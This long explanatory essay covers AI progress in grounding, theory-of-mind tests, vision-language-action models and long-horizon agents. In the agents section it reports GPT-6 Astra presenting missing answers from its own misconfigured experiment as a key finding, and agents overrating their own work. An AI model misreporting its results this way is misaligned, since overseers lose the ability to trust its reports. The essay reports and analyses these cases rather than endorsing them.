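People blind from birth can talk sensibly about colours, and they learned most of what they say from other people. This seems to favour the critics, but Harnad's answer is that such a person has touched, heard and smelled many other things, and can build the meaning of "scarlet" from words already grounded in those experiences, just as "zebra" can be built from "horse" and "stripes". A model trained on text alone has no grounded words to start from.

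### What a text model learns about colour and space

Part of this dispute can be tested because colours have measurable relations to each other. For example, orange is closer to red than to green.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model examples that paired colour names with the red, green and blue values computers use to display them, such as "orange" with 255, 165, 0. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. Because the model might have memorised such pairs from the web, the researchers repeated the test with the whole colour space rotated, which gave every name a wrong code but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. The model did equally well both times, with the right name among its top three answers 36% of the time. That score is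 low but far above chance for a long list of colour names, and memory can't explain it in the rotated version.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT found similar evidence for space. A simple calculation on a text model's internal numbers could recover the rough latitude and longitude of cities.

More recent work puts limits on these findings. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal arrangement of colours across languages and with CIE-LAB, a standard map of how different colours look to people. The arrangements matched fairly well between languages but only weakly with the map, and the weak match faded in other layers of the network. The models seem to have learned how people name colours more than how colours look. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites earlier research that did find a match with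 human perception, and a study in which text-only models rated words on many qualities. Their ratings were closest to people's on abstract qualities and less close on sensory and motor ones.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes a distinction that fits most of this. A model can work out which concepts are similar and how they combine because text contains their names and the relations between them, but text does not contain what those concepts look, sound or feel like. Harnad was therefore right that something is missing, but he greatly underestimated how much a system could do without it.

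### The chocolate in the drawer

Brooks illustrated an eight-year-old's social understanding with a girl who knows that her mother still thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's beliefs theory of mind, and stories like this one have been their standard test of it since the 1980s. Children usually begin to pass at about four.

Language models did surprisingly well at first. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a finding by the psychologist Michal Kosinski that a GPT-3.5 model got 93% right, as a nine-year-old would. Kosinski then made the test stricter. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that no model could have memorised them. To get credit for a story, a model also had to answer correctly when the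 character did know the truth, and when the two places were swapped. On this version, the same GPT-3.5 model solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

Tomer Ullman of Harvard showed in 2023 how a model could pass a false-belief test for the wrong reason. In a classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", can't see inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. It had apparently learned what usually comes next in such stories.

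Later models have done better. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which large commercial models matched older children and adults. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models trained to reason cope better with altered stories. They have been weaker on nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks her brother thinks.

Researchers still disagree about what passing a false-belief test shows. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* treats acting as if one had a skill and having it as the same thing, which settles the question by definition. Others doubt that the test is a clean measure even for people. Some psychologists hold that children under two can pass when the test doesn't depend on complicated language, while others think that only the versions with language test real understanding of beliefs.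 In an experiment described in a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, adults who knew where an object really was overestimated the chance that a character with a false belief would look there.

Ullman's examples are good evidence that the early scores were too high. They are weaker evidence about newer models, and critics who alter the tests each time models improve need to check that people pass the altered versions too. A more lasting problem is that the tests use written stories, in which the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. The girl in Brooks's example has to notice her mother putting the chocolate away, notice that she has left the room, and see why both matter.

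### When language and reasoning arrived

| | Demonstration | Parity | Dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1966 for a scripted program; 2020 for open-ended text | 2025, in five-minute typed chats | About 2023 for everyday questions; not yet where a wrong fact is costly |
| Written reasoning | 1956 for proving simple theorems; 2022 for word problems | 2023 on school examinations; 2025 at Olympiad gold standard | About 2025 where a program or an expert checks the answer |
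| Social understanding | 2023 | 2023–24 on written false-belief stories; not shown for watching people | Not yet |

The parity date for conversation comes from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character and 36% when it was not. Harnad had dismissed this kind of result in 2001, writing that fooling 70% of people once is scientifically meaningless because the proper test is whether a machine can keep up the correspondence for a lifetime.

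## Joining sight, language and action in one network

To follow the chocolate-in-the-drawer story in a real kitchen, a machine has to connect its camera images with knowledge about drawers and mothers. In the 2000s engineers tried to do this by passing messages between separately built programs. Since about 2021 they have mostly turned images, sounds and movements into tokens, so that one network can process them together with words.

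### Modules that send each other messages

In *Integrated A.I. systems* (2007), Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, described the links between the parts of a mind as couplings, which can be simple or rich. A smoke detector that sends a robot only a yes or no has a simple coupling with it. A rich coupling carries much more information, as when a person's knowledge of a room affects what she notices in it. Thórisson thought that many parts of the mind are richly coupled, so a model of one part built in isolation would be wrong as well as incomplete.

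Many of the obstacles Thórisson listed were more ordinary. Students wrote programs in different languages with little documentation, and the next students wrote them again, which he guessed might slow research tenfold. He and his colleagues promoted a standard message format called OpenAIR. One module posts a message, such as "left hand pointing, from 12.4 to 12.9 seconds", and the software delivers it to every module that subscribes to that type of message. In nine weeks, five master's students used this approach to build a virtual character that could interact with a person wearing see-through glasses. But OpenAIR standardized only how messages were delivered, and Thórisson thought it would be far harder to standardize what their contents meant.

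He expected engineers to keep building such systems by hand. He knew of no "golden algorithm" that would make an intelligent system develop on its own, and he thought using the neuron as the building block would be a mistake. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, too many for anyone to connect by hand. He expected that a simulation that evolved the connections would need more computing power than researchers would have for decades.

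Other researchers started with a cognitive architecture, a general plan of a mind that specifies its modules, its memories and how they interact. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human behaviour, and Soar, which is used more for building general agents. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the modules for perception, movement, facts and skills in both architectures communicate almost entirely through a shared working memory.

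Suppose the perception module writes to this memory that object 7 is a glass and is at the table's edge. The skill module has a rule for glasses at edges, so it writes a command to push object 7 back, and the movement module carries it out. The next cycle starts from the changed memory. People who use these systems to model human thought assume a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Such a system can learn new facts and rules, but it can't change its modules or the connections between them.

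This arrangement works well if something reliable writes "glass" and "edge" into the memory. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 architectures and found that the major ones had historically concentrated on reasoning. Vision was the most common sense, but more than half of the architectures simulated it. Simulated vision usually supplies ready-made labels, colours and coordinates, which skips most of the problem of seeing. Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised that very few architectures used deep learning, four years after its success on ImageNet.

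### How one wrong word travels down a chain

CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) was one of the largest attempts to join modules. The research institute SRI led it as part of a DARPA programme. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the programme at five years, $150 million and more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. The aim was an office assistant that could reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and cope with surprises. By 2006 it had a task manager that could, for example, detect that the user had too little travel money for a conference and suggest applying for a grant. CALO's modules exchanged messages and shared one vocabulary of office concepts.

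Another part of CALO took notes at meetings. *The CALO Meeting Assistant System* (Tur, Stolcke and colleagues, 2010) describes a chain in which a speech recogniser transcribed the recording and later modules split the words into sentences, labelled each one as a question, statement or suggestion, and looked for tasks people had agreed to do. The invented example below follows the order of those modules.

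| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| What the speaker said | We should not order the desks until Joe signs |
| Speech recogniser | we should now order the desks until joe signs |
| Sentence splitter | We should now order the desks. Until Joe signs. |
| Sentence labeller | Suggestion: order the desks |
| Task detector | To do: order the desks |

The recogniser made one mistake. Every later module handled its input sensibly but, as on Brachman's help line, had no recording to check it against.

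CALO's speech recogniser got 26.0% of words wrong when it processed a meeting afterwards and 39.7% when it worked live. The modules that used its transcripts did worse than they did on human ones. In tests on another set of meetings, sentence splitting got 20% to 25% worse. Even on human transcripts, the task detector scored only about 45% on a measure that combines the share of real tasks it found with the share of its detections that were correct.

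Some modules were affected much less. Dividing a meeting into topics hardly got worse, probably because it depends on the vocabulary of a long stretch of talk rather than on any single word. The designers also reduced the problem by giving the module that extracted task descriptions several possible versions of a word, and by letting users correct the results.

It was harder to make up for information that no module passed on. If somebody says "could you send it?", the assistant has to work out who "you" is. Tur and colleagues found in a separate experiment that the most useful clue was where the speaker was looking. CALO's meeting assistant could not process video, so it did not have that clue.

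SRI used the work to create Siri, which became a separate company in 2007. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011.

### A picture as 576 tokens

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same for a caption. A training batch of four pictures and their four captions would have sixteen possible pairs. Training moves the two vectors in each of the four true pairs closer together and those in each of the twelve false pairs further apart. The real batches had 32,768 pictures and as many captions. To name an object, CLIP compares a photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a leopard" and picks the closest phrase. It got 76% of ImageNet's test photographs right on the first guess without training on any of ImageNet's labelled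 examples.

CLIP could only score how well a text fitted a picture, so it could not write an answer to a question. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, solved this by connecting an already trained vision network to an already trained language model. It left the weights of both unchanged and inserted new layers between the language model's existing ones. Each new layer let the language model use 64 visual tokens that summarised the picture. A multiplier on the layer's output started at zero, so the language model at first worked exactly as before, and training could increase the influence of the pictures only as it proved useful.

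Given 32 examples of each task, Flamingo beat the best specialised systems on 6 of 16 tests, even though those systems had trained on about a thousand times as much data for each task. It was well behind on some others, scoring 67.6% against 80.2% on a standard test of questions about photographs.

The simplest version came a year later. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected CLIP's vision network to Vicuna, a freely available language model, and called the result LLaVA. The process is easiest to follow in LLaVA-1.5, an improved model from the same year:

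1. The software scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14. There are 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 patches, and each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.
2. CLIP's vision network turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its 24 layers also mix information between patches, so the vector for a wheel partly reflects the car around it.
3. A small connecting network turns each vector into one of 4,096 numbers, which is the length that the smaller version of Vicuna uses for a word.
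4. The language model receives these 576 visual tokens together with the tokens of the question, and predicts the answer one token at a time.

In the original LLaVA, the third step was a single multiplication,

H = W · Z,

where Z is a patch's vector, W a table of learned weights and H the resulting visual token. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0.5, −1) and (0, 3). Then H is (2, 0, 3). LLaVA-1.5 uses two such multiplications with a simple adjustment between them, which takes about 21 million weights, or 0.3% of the size of the language model.

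From there on, the language model processes tokens from pictures and tokens from words with the same arithmetic. In each layer, it calculates how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the most relevant ones.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. First they adjusted only W, using 595,000 captioned pictures, until the language model could reproduce a caption from the visual tokens. Then they adjusted W and the language model together on 158,000 questions and answers about pictures. GPT-4 had written these from captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, without receiving the pictures.

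In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 1.2 million public examples in about a day, using one machine with eight graphics processors. The model got the best results of any comparable model on 11 tests. On a test of open-ended questions about pictures, the biggest single gain came from switching to a larger language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, credits most of LLaVA's abilities to its training rather than to any complexity in its design.

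Joining the two networks took little computation, although training each of them beforehand had taken a great deal. Thórisson was right that nobody could connect neurons by hand, but he did not foresee that training would set billions of connections between simplified neurons without anyone simulating evolution.

### Several inputs from the start

The next step was to train one network on several kinds of input from the start. Google has described its Gemini models this way since the first one in December 2023. Meta published more detail about Chameleon, a 2024 model that turned each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, much as text models use a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. The same network could then predict either kind of token, so it could produce both pictures and text. Training was unstable until the researchers changed how the network scaled some of its internal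 values, so this approach took more engineering than LLaVA's connector.

The advantage of a single network is clearest in speech. Until 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. The average delay with GPT-4 was 5.4 seconds, and the model that wrote the reply received only words, so it had no access to the speaker's tone or to background noise. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, sound and pictures, and it answered speech in about a third of a second on average.

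Leading companies publish little about how they build their newest models, and not every current model works this way. The Alibaba model that Zhan and colleagues tested still has separate visual and language parts.

### Movements as tokens

A network can handle movements as tokens, just as it handles patches of a photograph. DeepMind showed this in 2022 with Gato, a fairly small network trained on 604 tasks. It could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, in each case by predicting the next token.

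Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, applied the idea to a model that had already learned from web pictures and text. It describes each robot movement with eight numbers. Three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how it turns, one sets the gripper, and one marks whether the task is finished. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous number into 256 equal intervals and uses one token for each interval. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each interval covers about 0.08 centimetres, and a movement of 2.5 centimetres to the right becomes interval 160. The model reads the camera picture and the instruction, then writes the eight numbers as it would write a sentence.

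The researchers kept training RT-2 on web data while it learned from robot recordings, so that it would keep its general knowledge. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for RT-1, an earlier model without the web training. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, although it had not learned about extinction from the robot recordings. But it learned no new physical skills from the web and could only apply the movements in its robot recordings to new objects and instructions. The largest version was also slow, choosing one to three movements a second.

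Models that combine sight, language and action in this way are called vision-language-action models. Those of 2025 and 2026 differ from RT-2 mainly in how they produce movement. A robot with two arms may have 14 joints and grippers to control, which at 50 updates a second requires 700 numbers every second, too many to predict one by one. Physical Intelligence's models instead start with a block of random numbers covering the next second or so. A small network adjusts the whole block about ten times, bringing it closer each time to a smooth, sensible movement. The company's π0.5, from 2025, also generates a text description of the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, before it produces the movement.

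Figure's Helix, also from 2025, runs two networks at different speeds. A large one interprets the pictures and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one sets the joint positions 200 times a second. Helix 02 added the even faster whole-body controller.

The message between Helix's networks is a vector whose meaning nobody specified, although the split into two networks looks like a return to modules. Figure trained the two together, so when a movement is wrong, backpropagation corrects the large network as well as the small one. In CALO's chain, a wrong entry on the task list did not help improve the speech recogniser. It is still unclear how far back such corrections should go. Physical Intelligence found in 2025 that corrections from a newly added movement network could damage the knowledge already in the larger network, so its researchers blocked them and used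 tokens to train the larger network on movement.

Modules that communicate in an agreed format have also come back, and the format is now ordinary language or program code. Liu and colleagues mention several systems from 2023 in which a language model directs separate vision programs. In Apple's experiment, Claude similarly controlled a robot arm through code.

### What a joined network can ignore

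A network given two inputs may ignore one if the other is enough for a low error. Researchers noticed this in 2017 in a popular set of questions about photographs. The answer to questions beginning "Do you see a" was "yes" 87% of the time, so a program could do well on them without the photograph. The researchers rebuilt the set so that each question came with two similar photographs that had different answers.

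Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, because its training had included few short answers. Even when it used a picture, it could misread it. Shown a fridge with yogurt and strawberries in it, it answered that the fridge contained strawberry yogurt. Liu and colleagues suggested that it sometimes treated a picture as a bag of patches, identifying the right things but not how they were related.

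One input can also override another. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. CLIP had learned from web pictures and their captions, and the words in a picture are often the best guide to its caption.

A version of this problem matters more in robots. *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 test of vision-language-action models in simulation, found that the models it examined largely ignored their instructions, because the arrangement of objects usually indicated the task. If every recording of a bowl next to a cube ends with the cube in the bowl, a model can learn to put it there without using the instruction. The same models did badly when the camera moved slightly. Better training data can reduce such faults, as it did for the questions about photographs, but developers have to find each shortcut before they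 can remove it.

### Connected or integrated

Thórisson and Nivel argue in *Holistic Intelligence* that attention, learning and a sense of time affect most of what a mind does, so engineers cannot add them as components. They were criticising software built from components, not neural networks, but their argument applies quite well to LLaVA. Its vision network turns the picture into 576 vectors without using the question, so the vectors are the same whether the user asks about the weather or the number of baskets on a stall. A person would look at different parts of the picture for each question.

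Later designs have weakened this objection. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes a system that feeds information from every fourth layer of the vision network into every fourth layer of the language model, so the language model can use fine detail as well as the finished summary. Models that can request close-ups, as in Zhan and colleagues' method, go further, because what the vision network receives next depends on the question.

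The part of the argument about learning still stands. These networks' weights normally stay fixed after training, so a robot that drops a slippery glass on Monday has learned nothing from it by Tuesday unless the system saved a note about the drop. People's senses, movements and knowledge all change with use, and they change each other.

Harnad would also object that LLaVA joins a text model to a vision network with 21 million weights, which looks very much like the meeting in the middle that he had ruled out. But the vision network, CLIP, had learned from captions, so language had already shaped how it sorted images. It had also learned to link names to sensory patterns, roughly as he had suggested a neural network could. He was wrong about the order of learning, because LLaVA's language model had learned words from years' worth of text before it received any pictures.

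Whether a network that joins sight, language and action counts as integrated depends partly on what the term is meant to explain. The practical test of joining is whether a system uses each input when it matters. Current models often do this, but not reliably.

### When joining arrived

| | Demonstration | Parity | Dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and language | 2014 for one-sentence captions; 2022 for open questions | Close on easy questions; not yet on children's puzzles | About 2023 for describing a picture to someone who can check; not yet unsupervised |
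| Sight, language and action | About 1970 with modules, in Shakey; 2022 in one network, in Gato | Not yet for housework | Not yet in homes |

Both general vision and the joining of sight with language date to 2022, the year of Flamingo, which could answer open questions about photographs only after DeepMind had connected its vision network to a language model. Machine vision became general by being joined to language, whereas the expectation around 2000 was that vision would come first.

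## Carrying long tasks to the end without help

A network with fixed weights can still spend hours on one task if a program around it keeps notes. A model run this way is called an agent. It repeatedly acts through tools, receives the result and chooses the next action. By late 2026, agents could finish long tasks quite reliably when a program could grade the result, but they did much worse when a person had to judge the work.

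### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner asks an AI agent to find and fix the cause.

1. A program called a scaffold gives the model the owner's request and a list of tools, such as searching files, editing them and running commands.
2. The model writes an action, for example a search of the shop's code for the word "payment". The model only produces text, so the scaffold carries out the search.
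3. The scaffold adds the result to a running record, which now contains the request, the search and the names of three files.
4. The model receives the whole record and writes the next action. It opens one of the files and finds that the shop sends the payment request again whenever the connection is slow.
5. The model changes the code and checks the change by simulating a slow connection. If the shop still charges twice, that result goes into the record and the loop continues.

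This is much like the cycle in Soar and ACT-R, but the running record replaces the shared working memory, and nobody has written rules for what to do next.

The loop can fail because of the record. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so on a long task the scaffold usually replaces the older part of the record with a summary. If the owner mentioned at the start that refunds go through the same code as charges, and the summary leaves this out, the agent may fix the charges and break the refunds. An agent can also fail to collect the facts in the first place. Schreiner's *New benchmark reveals top AI models solve only 3%* describes a test by Artificial Analysis that spreads the information for a project of several weeks over emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, fully solved 3% of the tasks.

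Agents also make mistakes without noticing them. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, has tested models on work that its staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

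An agent can also get every fact right but choose badly which ones to include. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it for a chart. The model included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

### How small errors add up

If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n.

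| Steps done correctly | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, but one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

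The calculation changes a great deal if the agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error in a share e of its steps, and notices and repairs a share c of those errors. The share of steps that leave a lasting error is then

e × (1 − c)

If 1% of steps contain an error and nine in ten of those errors are repaired, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, so the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten raises the success rate as much as making a tenth as many. It is also often easier, because a test that runs in seconds can reveal a mistake that even a careful programmer sometimes makes.

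But the check has to be good enough to find the error. GPT-6 Astra could see its empty answers but misinterpreted them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center therefore added a second agent that opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the client's brief. The first agent then revises its work until the second approves it or the budget runs out. This improved the results.

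The formula also treats all steps as equally hard, which they rarely are. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated network test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If all steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would imply about 96% reliability per step, and the seven failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They ended after about 18. Ten attempts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a handful of hard steps late in the test would explain the difference better than errors spread evenly across the steps.

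### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of long unaided work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The measure describes a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR currently measures task length. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates.

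An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, if h is two hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

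Between 2019 and early 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth then sped up, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

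The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5, released six months earlier, the doubling time would be about five months at the lower end and less than six weeks at the upper end. METR (2026) also found that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modeling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

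A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can score. The people who set the times had no background in the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score.

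A 50% success rate can combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result all six times. So an agent's success depends much more on the task than on luck, and trying again often won't help.

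### Tasks with a clear finish

The strongest results of late 2026 come from tests where success is easy to recognise. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both OpenAI models completed the test on its hardest simulated company network unaided. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the test was easier than a real attack would be. The result is still impressive as a measure of persistence, since about eight months earlier Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts on an easier network.

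Progress in games has been similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty level.

Using ordinary software is harder for agents because they have to work from pictures. The agent receives a screenshot, clicks or types something, and receives a new screenshot. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations.

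Another test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour working days in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. Fairly small differences in reliability at each step would compound into a gap this wide. If a day had 100 steps, a model would need to get 99.6% of them right to finish 70% of days, and one that got 98% right would finish 13%.

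### Work that people have to judge

Epoch tested AI models on 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues write that every one of these results would have been sent back for revision if a human had submitted it.

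A new round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to fix their mistakes.

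The result is slightly less striking because the October test leaves out some of the work that models can already do. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

METR found a similar weakness when it added open-ended tasks to its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe abilities that are growing fast and getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

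AI research is an important example because it includes both kinds of work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports success rates from a November follow-up. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help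 and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The two announcements are compatible, since an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with time horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The extrapolation probably explains some of this gap, since it goes beyond the range where METR trusts its own measurements. But METR had already warned that real work is messier than its tasks, so some gap is unsurprising.

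The clearest test on paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with up to 24 hours for each project and access to more than 30 professional programs.

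That is rapid progress, but five out of six projects still fail. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs looked careless on closer inspection. Another client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

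Such projects are hard for models to grade as well as to complete. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched that of human graders. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the projects, whereas people accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover the fake bathroom, and it won't do that if it can't operate the software well. This also limits how much a second agent can help by checking the first one's work, at least on visual projects.

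### Is this the integration that was expected last?

Long unaided work has come last of the three things that "integration" can mean, and it is still incomplete. In that sense, the people who expected integration to come last were right. But Bobrow and Brachman had called for better ways of putting components together, whereas agents learned to work for longer mainly because the general model inside a simple loop improved. Brooks came closer when he asked for an architecture that would give a machine an ongoing existence of its own.

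Goertzel's theory predicted that a mind with most of its parts would perform poorly until the last ones were in place. Success on long tasks did arrive rather suddenly, but steady improvement in the reliability of each step can explain this without any missing part, because errors compound. As the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99% and then to 99.9%, success on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 37% to 90%.

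The cause of the remaining failures is less clear. If models failed mainly because they struggle to coordinate many steps, they should succeed less often on longer tasks. They do on METR's software tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index the success rate doesn't fall as the time a professional needed for the project increases. Current models finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Length seems to matter mostly among tasks of the same kind.

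Perception explains part of the rest. Music and fast games depend on hearing and sight, and an agent that checks a 3D model has to recognise a badly shaped one. But most of the failures on Epoch's research tasks were not perceptual. GPT-6 Astra could see both the token limit it had set and the missing answers, but didn't connect them. This looks more like poor judgement than a failure of integration, since anyone who asked whether the surprising result was their own fault would have found the connection at once.

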